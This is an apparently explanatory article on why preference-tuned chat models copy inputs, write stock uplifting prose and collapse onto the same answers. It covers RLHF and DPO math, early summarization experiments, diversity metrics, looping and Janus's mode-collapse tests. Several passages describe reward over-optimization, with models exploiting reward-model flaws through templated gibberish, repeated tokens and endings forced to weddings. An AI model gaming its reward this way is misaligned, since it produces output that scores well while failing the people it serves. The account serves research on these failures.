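# Repetition, uplifting filler and mode collapse in chat models tuned on human preferences

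## How chat models are tuned, and the three faults in question

Chat models are language models trained further to answer like an assistant. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Part of the extra training rewards answers that people (or, increasingly, other models standing in for people) rate above the alternatives. Users and researchers have long complained about three faults: the models copy or restate what the user just gave them, write cheerful stock prose, and return nearly the same joke, poem or story every time somebody asks for one.

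Human ratings may not explain all three faults. A chat model goes through several kinds of training before anyone talks to it, and any of them could affect its style. The way a program samples text from the finished model also affects the output. Telling these causes apart requires some technical background.

### Next tokens, sampling and temperature

A language model takes in a string of tokens (chunks of text, often a word or part of a word) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one, appends it to the string and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer ends. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers adjust the model to give high probability to the token that actually comes next in existing text. This stage usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to Lambert in *Lecture 1* of a 2026 course on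 post-training. The resulting model is called a base model.

A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the picking step favors likely words. Suppose a model continues "The cat slept on the" with "mat" at 0.6, "sofa" at 0.3 and "roof" at 0.1. A temperature of 1 leaves those probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. As T approaches zero, the probability of "mat" approaches 1. Many programs also apply a cutoff known as top-p, which removes the least likely words. With a top-p of 0.85, the program picks only between "mat" and "sofa".

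Sampling settings such as temperature and top-p change how varied a model's output looks. In *Olmo 3*, the technical report on a family of open models, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) ran their standard chat evaluations at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, but raised the temperature to 1.0 "to encourage diversity" in an experiment that gave the model many attempts at each problem. A study that compares the variety of two models has to use the same settings for both, or the difference may come from the sampling.

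### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert's lecture illustrates this with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into one that responds this way.

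Tuning usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good example answers and train the model to predict the answers token by token, as in pretraining. The model picks up the style of the examples, which are now often written by another chat model. For the conversational version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues replaced older example answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers by GPT-4.1. A phrase that GPT-4.1 overuses could enter a model this way before any tuning on human preferences.

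In the next stage, preference tuning, a judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training pushes the model toward the kind of answer that wins. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook, describes the model as learning largely style at this stage, plus subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the winner is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Judges are also known to give too much weight to an answer's opening, length, formatting and flattery. Although the best-known method has "human feedback" in its name, much of the feedback now comes from AI.

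The newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks the model's answer, by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running code against tests, and the model gets a reward if it passes. In its pure form, RLVR doesn't reward matters of taste. But the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 also includes ordinary chat prompts, for which a language model scores the quality of the response from 0 to 1. A training stage labelled "RLVR" may therefore include rewards based on a model's judgment.

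In Lambert's rough chronology, developers of open models focused on simple SFT in 2023, preference tuning in 2024, RLVR and long multi-stage recipes in 2025, and training for agents in 2026. Results from a 2023 chat model may therefore reflect a training process that few developers still use.

### The RLHF objective and its optimum

The classic form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to that feedback, and optimizing the language model against the reward model.

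The reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a score r(x, y). Developers fit it so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts how often people prefer the first answer to the second. Under the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, an answer has a 50 percent chance of being preferred if the scores are equal and a 73 percent chance if its score is one point higher.

Optimization then looks for the language model π that maximizes

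$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the expected reward: on average, how highly does the reward model score this model's answers? The second is the KL penalty. It measures how far the model has moved from a reference model π_ref, normally the one that came out of SFT. To compute it, take the model's own answers and average how much more probable each has become (the logarithm of its new probability minus the logarithm of its old one). The number β sets the price of moving.

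The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a strong optimizer finds the places where the approximation is wrong. Lambert's *Over Optimization* gives examples, including verbose, confident answers that score well without helping anybody, and rare tokens repeated because of a quirk in the reward model. Casper and colleagues note that without the penalty, models often end up producing nonsense. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty is also meant to maintain diversity and stop the model from collapsing onto single high-reward answers.

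How well it does that job depends on β, and the dependence is easy to see because the best possible π has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability of giving the answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Z is the rescaling constant.

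Suppose the reference model tells five jokes equally often, 20 percent each, and the reward model scores one of them a single point above the other four, which tie. With β at 1, that joke's share rises to 40 percent. With β at 0.5 it is 65 percent, and with β at 0.1 it is 99.98 percent. A one-point lead corresponds to winning 73 percent of comparisons, so with β at 0.1 a joke that loses more than a quarter of its comparisons replaces the others almost completely. These β values mean little in isolation, since only the ratio r/β matters, but the weighting is exponential at any reward scale.

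Under the same formula, two answers with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model. A reward that scored equally good answers equally would therefore preserve the variety among them. That variety shrinks if judges consistently rate familiar-sounding text slightly higher.

All this describes the optimum, and real training can stop well short of it. Developers can also change the objective. Ettinger and colleagues removed the KL penalty from the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 to allow larger updates. They describe this as common practice and report that training stayed stable.

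### DPO, another route to the same optimum

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the reward model. Their trick is to read the formula for the optimum backwards. If the best model is a function of the reward, then the reward is a function of the best model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

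The constant Z involves a sum over every possible answer, which makes it hopelessly expensive to estimate. But a comparison between two answers to one prompt depends only on the difference between their rewards, and Z is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss function containing nothing except probabilities under the two models. Let g(y) be the logarithm of how many times more probable answer y is under the model in training than under the reference model. With y_w as the winning answer and y_l as the losing one, the loss is

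$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Each training step makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, with the largest effect on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

In theory, RLHF and DPO have the same objective, but they train on different data. RLHF generates new answers from the model as it trains and scores them, while DPO uses a fixed set of answer pairs, which other models may have written. Lambert estimates in his lecture that DPO achieves roughly 80 percent or more of the final performance with far less effort. A loss of variety measured under one method may not be the same size under the other.

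### The faults, with examples

One fault is copying or restating the input. For example, a user writes that the boiler has stopped working and asks what to check first. The reply opens with "It sounds like your boiler has stopped working and you would like to know what to check first," which tells the user nothing new. In the extreme case, a user asks for a summary of an article and gets back the article's own opening sentences.

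**Formulaic positive prose** is uplifting writing that would fit many different pieces with little change. For example, a model asked for a short story about a fisherman who loses his boat might end it with "As the sun rose over the harbour, he understood that the sea had given him more than it had taken." With different nouns, the same line could end a story about a bankrupt baker. This fault also includes verbal tics, which are words or constructions that a model uses far more often than comparable human writers do.

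**Loss of range** means that a model gives many people the same answer to an open-ended request. If twenty people each ask for the name of a village in a fantasy novel, seventeen might get Willowbrook. It's a good name, so none of the seventeen has reason to complain, and none can find out that the other sixteen got it too.

The online essay *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that tuning makes the default answer better and more polished, while the loss of variety is noticeable only across many outputs. This partly explains why developers tolerate the problem.

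Mode collapse is the technical name for this loss of range. A mode is a peak in a probability distribution, and a collapsed model puts most of its probability on a few peaks even when many answers would be acceptable. Casper and colleagues list it among the known problems of RLHF and suggest that the change of objective is part of the cause. Pretraining rewards matching the distribution of the training text, whereas reinforcement learning rewards giving high-scoring answers with high probability. They add that narrowing is sometimes desirable. If a model assigns 90 percent probability to the answer being yes, it should say "probably" every time rather than "yes" nine times out of ten and "no" the tenth, which would preserve variety without helping the user.

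Lambert says in the lecture that preference tuning makes models "richer and more flexible". He may mean that they get better at handling many kinds of request, which is compatible with mode collapse despite the apparent contradiction. A model can improve in this way and still give the same answer each time a request is repeated.

*Generative AI mode collapse* claims that the obvious remedy, raising the temperature, stops working on tuned models because the distribution is the same at every temperature. Taken literally, that is too strong, but raising the temperature can have little effect when one token is far more likely than the rest. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.999 and the only alternative has 0.001, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 raises the alternative to only about 3 percent. Much higher temperatures would make the alternative more common, but they would also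 produce a lot of junk elsewhere in the text.

Mode collapse is easy to confuse with model collapse. In model collapse, developers train a model on text that an earlier model generated, train another on that model's output, and so on, until unusual content thins out and errors accumulate. Mode collapse needs only one model and one round of tuning. The two processes can still overlap. The same essay argues that ChatGPT's text is now so common on the web and in training sets that even models without RLHF end up imitating its narrowness. The essay gives no measurements, but Olmo 3's SFT data includes answers from GPT-4.1, which shows one way this could happen.

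### Measuring how different the answers are

Say that five people ask a model to suggest something to do on a rainy Sunday, and get these replies:

1. Bake a loaf of bread.
2. Try making some homemade bread.
3. You could bake bread today.
4. Fresh bread is worth baking.
5. Visit the museum in town.

A reader sees two ideas, one of them four times. What would a computer see?

The simplest measure of diversity counts distinct word sequences. Of the 25 words in the replies, 21 are different. All 20 two-word sequences ("bake a", "a loaf" and so on) are different, so the model gets a perfect diversity score for two-word sequences even though the content of its replies hardly varies. The measure can also fail in the other direction, since five different activities described with the same sentence template would score badly.

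To get closer to content, researchers use sentence embeddings. An embedding model converts each sentence to a long list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings are close together. The diversity of a set is then the average distance between pairs. An ideal embedding that registered only the activity would put two replies about bread at distance 0, and a reply about bread and one about the museum at distance 1. With four replies about bread and one about the museum, four of the ten pairs are at distance 1, so the average is 0.4. Five different activities would give 1. Real embeddings are less exact and also reflect wording.

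An average distance of 0.4 is hard to picture. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), borrows an idea from ecology and gives something more readable: an effective number of different answers. Put the similarity of every pair of answers into a table with n rows and n columns, divide by n, and find the eigenvalues λ of that table, which are nonnegative and add up to 1. The score is then

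$$\exp\left(-\sum_{i} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

which is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues. As *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) explains, it equals 1 if all n answers are identical and n if they have nothing in common. For the rainy Sunday, counting only the activity, the eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2 (the rest are zero), and the score is 1.65. So the five replies are worth a bit more than one and a half answers, which seems about right.

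But the user has to choose what counts as similar. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) illustrates the method on coloured shapes, with a similarity of 1 if two items match in both shape and colour, 0.5 if they match in only one, and 0 if they match in neither. If we treat activity as the shape and wording as the colour, any two of the bread replies now have a similarity of 0.5, and the score for the same replies rises to 3.89. A Vendi score is close to meaningless without its similarity function, and scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same function.

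Researchers also differ in how they measure "output diversity". Some sample many answers to one prompt, and others collect answers to many different prompts. A model that always gave the same answer to a given question could still look varied on the second test, because the questions differ.

### OLMo, a model family with its training history on show

For most commercial models, the company keeps the intermediate versions private, so outsiders can't test whether a habit appeared at SFT or at preference tuning. OLMo is the main exception in the studies that follow. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, started the family with *OLMo* (2024), releasing the training data and code along with the model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) came with thousands of intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. For the third generation, which Ai2 spells Olmo,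 it promises in its announcement, *Olmo 3*, to release the whole "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint and dataset. Ai2 added five small base models to the family in *Introducing Olmicro* (November 30, 2026).

*Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes language models, uses OLMo models and the Swiss Apertus because their training data are known and their developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. Researchers studying style can give the same prompt to the base model, the SFT version, the DPO version and the final one, and see at which stage the answers change. Olmo 3 also has a branch, RL-Zero, that applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT first.

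The labels simplify these steps. Olmo 3 Instruct, the conversational branch, begins its SFT from a checkpoint that had already been through SFT on long reasoning traces, so going from "base" to "Instruct SFT" covers two rounds of imitation. The bigger complication is that no person chose between answers to produce the preference data. For many of the pairs, Ettinger and colleagues took the winner from a large model (Qwen3 32B) and the loser from a tiny one (Qwen3 0.6B), and for others a GPT model did the judging. The winners tended to be much longer, so for chat prompts the team kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens.

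There is also no obvious substitute. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. A drop in variety at the DPO stage of Olmo 3 would be evidence about training on preference pairs, but it couldn't show that human taste was to blame. The pairs reflect human taste only indirectly, through what the Qwen and GPT models learned in their own training.

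## Copying the input: from the first human-feedback summarizers to present chatbots

Copying appeared in one of the first experiments that tuned a language model on people's choices, in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The researchers compared the tuned model with an untuned version of itself. Their preference data came from human raters, whereas the preference pairs for Olmo 3 came from models.

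### The smart copiers of 2019

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Reddit is a discussion site where people often end a long post with a short summary marked TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). Raters saw a text with four candidate summaries and picked the best. The main models learned from 60,000 such choices through RLHF.

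After tuning, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71 percent of the time on Reddit and 98 percent on news. The team called them "smart copiers" because they varied which sentences they copied and rarely copied openings like "hi" or "hello". The untuned model also skipped greetings, so the reward may not have caused this.

The team counted how often each model began its summary with the first three words of the source, to see what the tuning had changed. They also checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset for accuracy.

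| Summaries by | Opens with the source's first three words (Reddit / news) | Accurate, out of 30 (Reddit / news) |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 1.3% / 10.4% | 6 / 6 |
| SFT model | 1.5% / 9.4% | 8 / 19 |
| Untuned model after preference tuning | 28.3% / 77.6% | 26 / 29 |
| SFT model after preference tuning | 7.9% / 16.6% | 11 / 20 |
| People | 0.6% / 5.1% | not checked |

Preference tuning increased copying both in the untuned model and in a model that had first learned to imitate human-written summaries, but far more in the untuned model. After preference tuning, the model that had learned from human-written summaries copied whole sentences only 6 percent of the time on Reddit and 30 percent on news. It was also much less accurate than the one tuned on preferences alone.

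That suggests one explanation, that copying is an easy way to be accurate. Four out of five of the untuned model's summaries were wrong, but the sentences it happened to copy were usually true. Raters had instructions to penalize invented information but none about copying, so they tended to prefer copied summaries. Preference tuning weights outputs exponentially by reward, so it can turn an occasional behavior like this into the usual one.

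Raters also preferred the copying model's summaries to the human-written ones, for 96 percent of Reddit posts and 84 percent of news articles. They liked the first three sentences of the source, pasted in unchanged, slightly better still. These results led Ziegler and colleagues to suspect a further cause, that some raters were hurrying. It takes seconds to see that a sentence comes from the article, while checking a paraphrase means understanding both texts, so a rater who mainly looked for copied sentences could work quickly.

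This was an inference from the raters' choices, since nobody watched how they worked. Agreement was certainly poor. Two researchers picked the same summary out of four about 60 percent of the time. A researcher and a rater did so 46 percent of the time according to the paper's main text, and 38 percent according to its appendix. Random picking would give 25 percent. The setup made this hard to fix because choices went into the reward model during training. By the time anyone noticed a careless rater, the model might already have learned from that person's choices.

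### Closer supervision of the raters

A year later, a team with several of the same members tried again in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They collected raters' choices in large batches, which left time for quality control. New raters went through paid training and, for some comparisons, learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Raters wrote down what they thought each summary meant before they read the original post and compared the two summaries, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The researchers also answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and fired the lowest performers.

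The researchers do not seem to have banned copying. The excerpt they published from the instructions lists essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, with no rule about reusing the post's wording. Raters now agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, slightly more than researchers agreed with each other (73 percent). Chance agreement was 50 percent because raters chose between two summaries instead of four.

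Stiennon and colleagues measured copying as the share of a summary's two-word sequences that also occur in the source in the same order. On Reddit posts, their pretrained models scored between 61 and 76 percent and their SFT models 48 to 49 percent. Of the two models tuned on human feedback, the smaller scored 53 percent and the larger 46 percent. Preference tuning therefore made the small model copy slightly more than the SFT model it started from, and the large model slightly less. Copying rates were higher on news articles but followed the same pattern.

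It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the raters. The 2020 models were larger, and they all went through supervised fine-tuning first. In 2019, that step had already cut whole-sentence copying of news from 98 to 30 percent with the old raters.

The 2019 and 2020 results can be compared more directly on summaries that copy a post's opening sentences. In 2019, raters preferred these to the human-written summary for 97 percent of Reddit posts, but in 2020 similar summaries of Reddit posts did badly. This is consistent with the explanation that raters were hurried, though the 2020 team had also removed the shortest human summaries, which tended to be poor.

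The news results fit this account less well. The better-trained raters still preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary, scoring them 6.23 out of 7 on average against 5.54. The researchers looked at the 20 most lopsided cases in a sample of 143 and found the preference for the copied text reasonable. Thirteen of those human-written summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. The human-written summaries were highlights from the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline.

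When comparing two summaries from the smaller SFT model, the researchers chose the one with more copied text 62 percent of the time, and raters did so 58 percent of the time. A mild preference for copied text can therefore arise without lazy raters, perhaps just because the model's paraphrases are unreliable.

### When the reward was optimized too hard

Stiennon and colleagues also varied the KL penalty to test the effect of optimizing harder against an earlier reward model. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more, people liked the summaries less, even though the reward model predicted they would like them more, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

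The worst of these summaries repeat the same odd phrases. For a 28-year-old Reddit user who wanted to learn gymnastics, the summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", followed by complaints about negative effects on his fitness. "Stubbornly postponees" is also used for a landlord who hasn't fixed a fridge and an employee who hasn't been replaced. Many of the summaries contain a string of question marks and end with a plea for help, often "pls halp".

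Extreme optimization for human preferences led the model to force every post into the same template rather than copy more, though it still conveyed each post's rough gist. The model had moved a KL distance of about 250 from its SFT starting point, compared with 14 and 18 for the team's two main models. Which fault appears under this much optimization probably depends on the particular reward model's mistakes. For example, the team's larger final reward model scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58 percent of the time.

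### Restating the request in current models

GPT-2 copied whole sentences from articles because they make a passable summary. Chatbots do something slightly different when they open by restating the user's question, and the best measurements of this habit come from emotional support conversations.

Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, gave Reddit posts from people seeking support to six chat models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. They then marked the passages in each reply that showed understanding by restating something the poster had said. Between 95 and 100 percent of the models' replies contained such a passage. The rate was nearly as high, at 91 percent, for people with a background in psychology whom they hired to answer some of the same posts.

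The models differed from the hired writers more in how predictably they used restatement. A typical reply alternates between restating the person's situation and validating their feelings, then moves to advice or information, with some restatement mixed in. In the first of two studies, this pattern matched 88 to 92 percent of the models' replies and 61 percent of the human ones. Readers also rated the models' replies as more empathic, with an average of about 4.2 against 3.7 for the human replies. The models would learn this pattern if raters rewarded it during tuning, but that link is a guess because Gueorguieva and colleagues did not test any base models.

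Restating a request may also help the model answer it. A language model reads from left to right, so it processes the first words of a prompt without access to the later ones. If the prompt appears twice, the model can use the whole first copy when processing each word of the second. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that doubling the prompt improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and reduced it in none when models answered without step-by-step reasoning. The paper adds that reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning often learn to repeat parts of the request by themselves. A model could learn this habit from rewards for correct answers, without any human preference ratings.

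This copying can become excessive. In *Copy Less, Ground More*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models arithmetic problems buried in irrelevant text. They then measured the share of three-token sequences in the models' working, written before the answer, that also occurred in the prompt. For Claude Opus 4.5, which copied least, this share rose from 20 percent with prompts of 8,000 tokens to 30 percent with 64,000. For Qwen-3.5-Plus it rose from 42 to 71 percent. Some of these matches could be accidental, but longer sequences hardly ever match by accident, and with the longest prompts more than half of the ten-token sequences written by a smaller Qwen model also appeared in the prompt.

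DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 55 to 64 percent of the longest problems when it copied less than 40 percent of its ten-token sequences. Above that level, its accuracy fell to 11 percent and then to zero, while its reasoning grew from about 21,000 tokens to more than 58,000. A model that is already failing to solve a problem may copy more, so the copying may not have caused the errors. But Fang and colleagues also changed the training to reward overlap with the relevant passages and penalize overlap with the rest. This reduced copying and raised average scores by up to 4.6 points compared with rewarding correct answers alone.

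Measurements are hard to find for two related complaints: that chatbots in role-plays repeat the user's own lines, and that models asked to improve a draft return it nearly unchanged. The closest thing to the first is in *Echoing* (2025), a study of AI agents talking to each other. In one conversation between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, the model playing a hotel customer confused the two roles rather than parroting its partner. It started to talk like the hotel's staff, saying "I've saved that offer for you".

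### Repetition within a conversation

Chat models also repeat themselves within a conversation, which is separate from giving different users the same answer. Some of this repetition is useful, so a test has to define what counts as a fault. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice assistants, penalizes an assistant for repeating, without being asked, times, amounts or other details it has already given. It exempts a final recap, a single read-back of something like a confirmation number, and repeating a policy to a user who keeps disputing it.

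*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) includes a quick check of six additional speech models on long inputs. All six ended up repeating themselves. Qwen2.5-Omni got stuck on one response after about 11 turns, while mini-omni2 stayed coherent until it was close to its context limit. Each model was run only once, and conditions differed between models, so the results show that the problem is easy to find but not how common it is.

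With text chatbots the evidence is more anecdotal. In *Patterns of Conversational Inertia Across Models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a user describes a long casual chat with GPT-5.2 in which the model kept ending its replies with offers that began "if you want". The user counted 13 of these offers. When the user complained that this sounded like a template, GPT-5.2 agreed, explained why at length, and made another offer. The post also includes the opposite of the complaint about unedited drafts. Gemini 3 Pro, asked only whether a draft was all right, replied with a list of improvements.

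The post's explanation, RLHF, is plausible for the first "if you want", since raters may well like an offer of further help. The thirteenth could also be copied from the input, because a chat model receives the whole conversation each time it replies, and by then the conversation contains twelve replies that end this way. Comparing the same model before and after preference tuning, with the same twelve offers already in the conversation, would help to separate the two causes.

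### Looping

A model caught in a loop repeats the same word, phrase or sentence endlessly. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, Lambert gives the example of a reply from over-optimized early chat models that consisted of the word "Javascript" repeated over and over. Preference tuning gone wrong can therefore produce loops, but models that were never preference-tuned produce them too.

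Repetition was a well-known problem before chatbots. Holtzman and colleagues (2020) showed that language models write generic, repetitive text at low temperature or with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation as a whole. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, credit them with bringing broad attention to the problem under the name "neural text degeneration".

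Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, show the same thing in a recent base model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They gave it the first 1,000 tokens of an article on Heidegger and let it write 1,000 more. At a temperature of 0.7, only 8 percent of the runs avoided collapse. In longer runs of 4,000 tokens, only 6 percent avoided it, even at a temperature of 1. In one run at 0.5, the model defined "the aestheticization of art" and then repeated the definition word for word until the end of the sample.

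Du and Tanaka-Ishii call this mode collapse, but they use the term for something that happens within a single text. They detect it by measuring how much the model's next-token probabilities still vary as the text goes on. This measure also detects softer cases, in which the model reuses a template or repeats a point in new words.

A model that starts repeating itself tends to continue, and a low temperature makes the loop harder to leave. Suppose a model has just written a sentence twice and gives a probability of 0.8 to writing it again and 0.2 to moving on. At a temperature of 1, the chance of five more repetitions in a row is 33 percent. At 0.5, the probability of each repetition rises to 0.94 and the chance of five in a row to 74 percent. In practice the chances are higher still, because each repetition tends to make the next one more likely. Du and Tanaka-Ishii weakened this feedback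 without retraining the model. They damped the most persistent patterns in its internal memory of the text as it wrote, which raised the share of runs that avoided collapse at a temperature of 0.7 from 8 to 56 percent.

A loop in a chatbot's output is evidence that preference tuning causes looping only if the same model looped less before tuning, at the same sampling settings. The broad trend also doesn't suggest that tuning is the main cause. Pipis and colleagues found little looping in several instruction-tuned models, and link the improvement over the years to larger models and better tuning data. Severe looping returned with reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues suspect that these models learn to return to earlier points from training examples in which the model repeatedly goes back over its own steps.

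## Wedding parties and the number 97: the first reports of mode collapse

Unlike looping, loss of range can't be seen in a single answer. In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher Janus compared how much answers to the same prompts varied in two OpenAI models: davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, and text-davinci-002, a later model tuned to follow instructions. The post popularized the term "mode collapse" for language models. Janus originally blamed RLHF in the title, but OpenAI had not used RLHF to train text-davinci-002.

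### A favorite random number

The number test used a short text in which somebody asks for a random integer between 0 and 100 and the reply breaks off just before the number. Janus looked at the probabilities the models gave to possible next tokens. Davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. Text-davinci-002 put much more on 97 than on any other number.

People who name a "random" number have favorites too, so a lopsided prediction isn't necessarily a fault. Janus therefore tried prompts in which someone rolls a fair die and reports the result. Text-davinci-002's predictions were still lopsided, this time favoring the highest number.

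Rewording the prompt slightly usually didn't change the tuned model's most likely number. A completely different prompt often produced a new one, typically 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of about 10 to 70 percent. An even spread would give each number about 1 percent. Janus got a fairly flat distribution by presenting the request as a session with a Python interpreter. In that format text-davinci-002 did better than davinci, but most of the improvement disappeared when Janus put the same code inside a chat. The tuned model could evidently still produce a spread of numbers, at least in a format unlike a question to an assistant.

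Other requests gave similar results. Asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 repeatedly replied that there is no one answer to this question, often assigning each successive token a probability above 99 percent. Janus also asked for a greentext, a 4chan story format written in short first-person lines, about a lawyer hired by a Google chatbot. The narrator repeatedly walked out soon after the story got underway. OpenAI's tuning examples are unlikely to have included many such stories, so Janus doubted that the model had memorized this ending.

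Janus then edited the answer about bugs partway through and let the model continue. In one test, Janus wrote a new second sentence saying that some people believe in bugs because they naively mistake shadows for substance. The model worked this in but still ended with its original closing sentence, word for word, which left the matter up to the individual. Janus called such endpoints attractors and found none in davinci, even at low temperatures.

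### Why a higher temperature did not help

Janus tested higher temperatures on the question about bugs. The answers hardly changed at 1.4. At 1.9 they stayed close to the model's usual answer at first, but soon a nonsense word would appear and make the rest incoherent.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the most likely token has a 99 percent probability, one sensible alternative has 0.99 percent, and 50,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.01 percent equally.

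| Temperature | Favorite | Sensible alternative | All unsuitable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.99% | 0.01% |
| 1.4 | 93.6% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| 1.9 | 41.4% | 3.7% | 54.9% |

Raising the temperature from 1.4 to 1.9 barely makes the alternative more likely, because the extra probability goes to the thousands of tokens that make no sense.

One commenter suggested that tuning teaches the model to stick to the answer it was already most likely to give, much as lowering the temperature would. That may explain part of the effect, but it doesn't fit the results for numbers very well. Strengthening davinci's most likely answer would have produced 42, and Janus found that the two models' rankings of the numbers were mostly unrelated.

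### Every story ends at a wedding

The post also passes on an anecdote from Paul Christiano, one of the pioneers of RLHF. While he was at OpenAI, his team accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model that scored how positive a text sounded. Whatever opening the model received, its continuation ended up at a wedding party. The story usually got there by reasonable steps, but at least once the model inserted a section break, abandoned the story and began an unrelated one about a wedding party.

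The model probably settled on weddings because a weak sentiment scorer rates them higher than some other happy events. Text about a wedding party is full of love, laughter, champagne and dancing. A reconciliation between two brothers may be just as happy, but the passage will also mention the quarrel, and a crude scorer may give it a lower score as a result.

Suppose the scorer gives a wedding ending 0.99 and a reconciliation 0.80. Before tuning, the model ends the story with the reconciliation 30 percent of the time and with a wedding once in 10,000 attempts. Under the formula for the RLHF optimum, the wedding becomes about 4.5 times as likely as the reconciliation when β is 0.02, and about 60,000 times as likely when β is 0.01. A small difference in score can therefore replace a common ending with one that the model almost never wrote before tuning.

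The score also doesn't depend on whether the ending suits the story, so the same scene scores well whether the story is about a shipwreck or a tax audit. But the KL penalty discourages abrupt changes of subject, which may be why the transitions usually made sense. Once a story has reached the wedding, the rest is an ordinary wedding scene, so the penalty for continuing is small.

The anecdote is second-hand, with no samples or counts, and the team only tried prompts from a fiction dataset. It is still a useful extreme case for thinking about uplifting prose. Developers of chat models don't normally reward cheerfulness alone, but the same exponential weighting applies if raters slightly prefer a hopeful last paragraph to a bleak one and the reward model learns this. The effect would be weaker than in the wedding case if raters also cared about fit, since a wedding is out of place in most stories,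 though a sunrise and a lesson learned are much easier to add.

### The correction

Later in November 2022, Janus noted at the top of the post that, according to several credible sources, OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Janus had discussed the model's odd behavior "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected. The observations were still valid, but something other than RLHF had to have caused the behavior.

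OpenAI then published an index of its models that described the method as supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that human labelers had rated 7 out of 7. *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, a post by the data-labeling company Scale, describes the method similarly. Human ratings still shaped the model by determining which outputs it imitated, but the training used no reward model.

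RLHF may have played an indirect part. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those earlier models had gone through RLHF and already had narrow habits, text-davinci-002 could have copied those habits. Leike didn't specify how OpenAI had trained the earlier models.

### The same test on an RLHF model

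In March 2023, researchers at Conjecture, the company where Janus had done the original work, repeated the number test with text-davinci-003. OpenAI had trained this model with RLHF, so the comparison now covered a base model, a supervised model and an RLHF model.

The team compared the entropy of the models' guesses. Entropy is zero when one answer is certain and highest when all answers are equally likely. For the integers from 0 to 100, the maximum is 4.6 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). OpenAI's interface didn't return a probability for every number, so the team could only give a range for each entropy.

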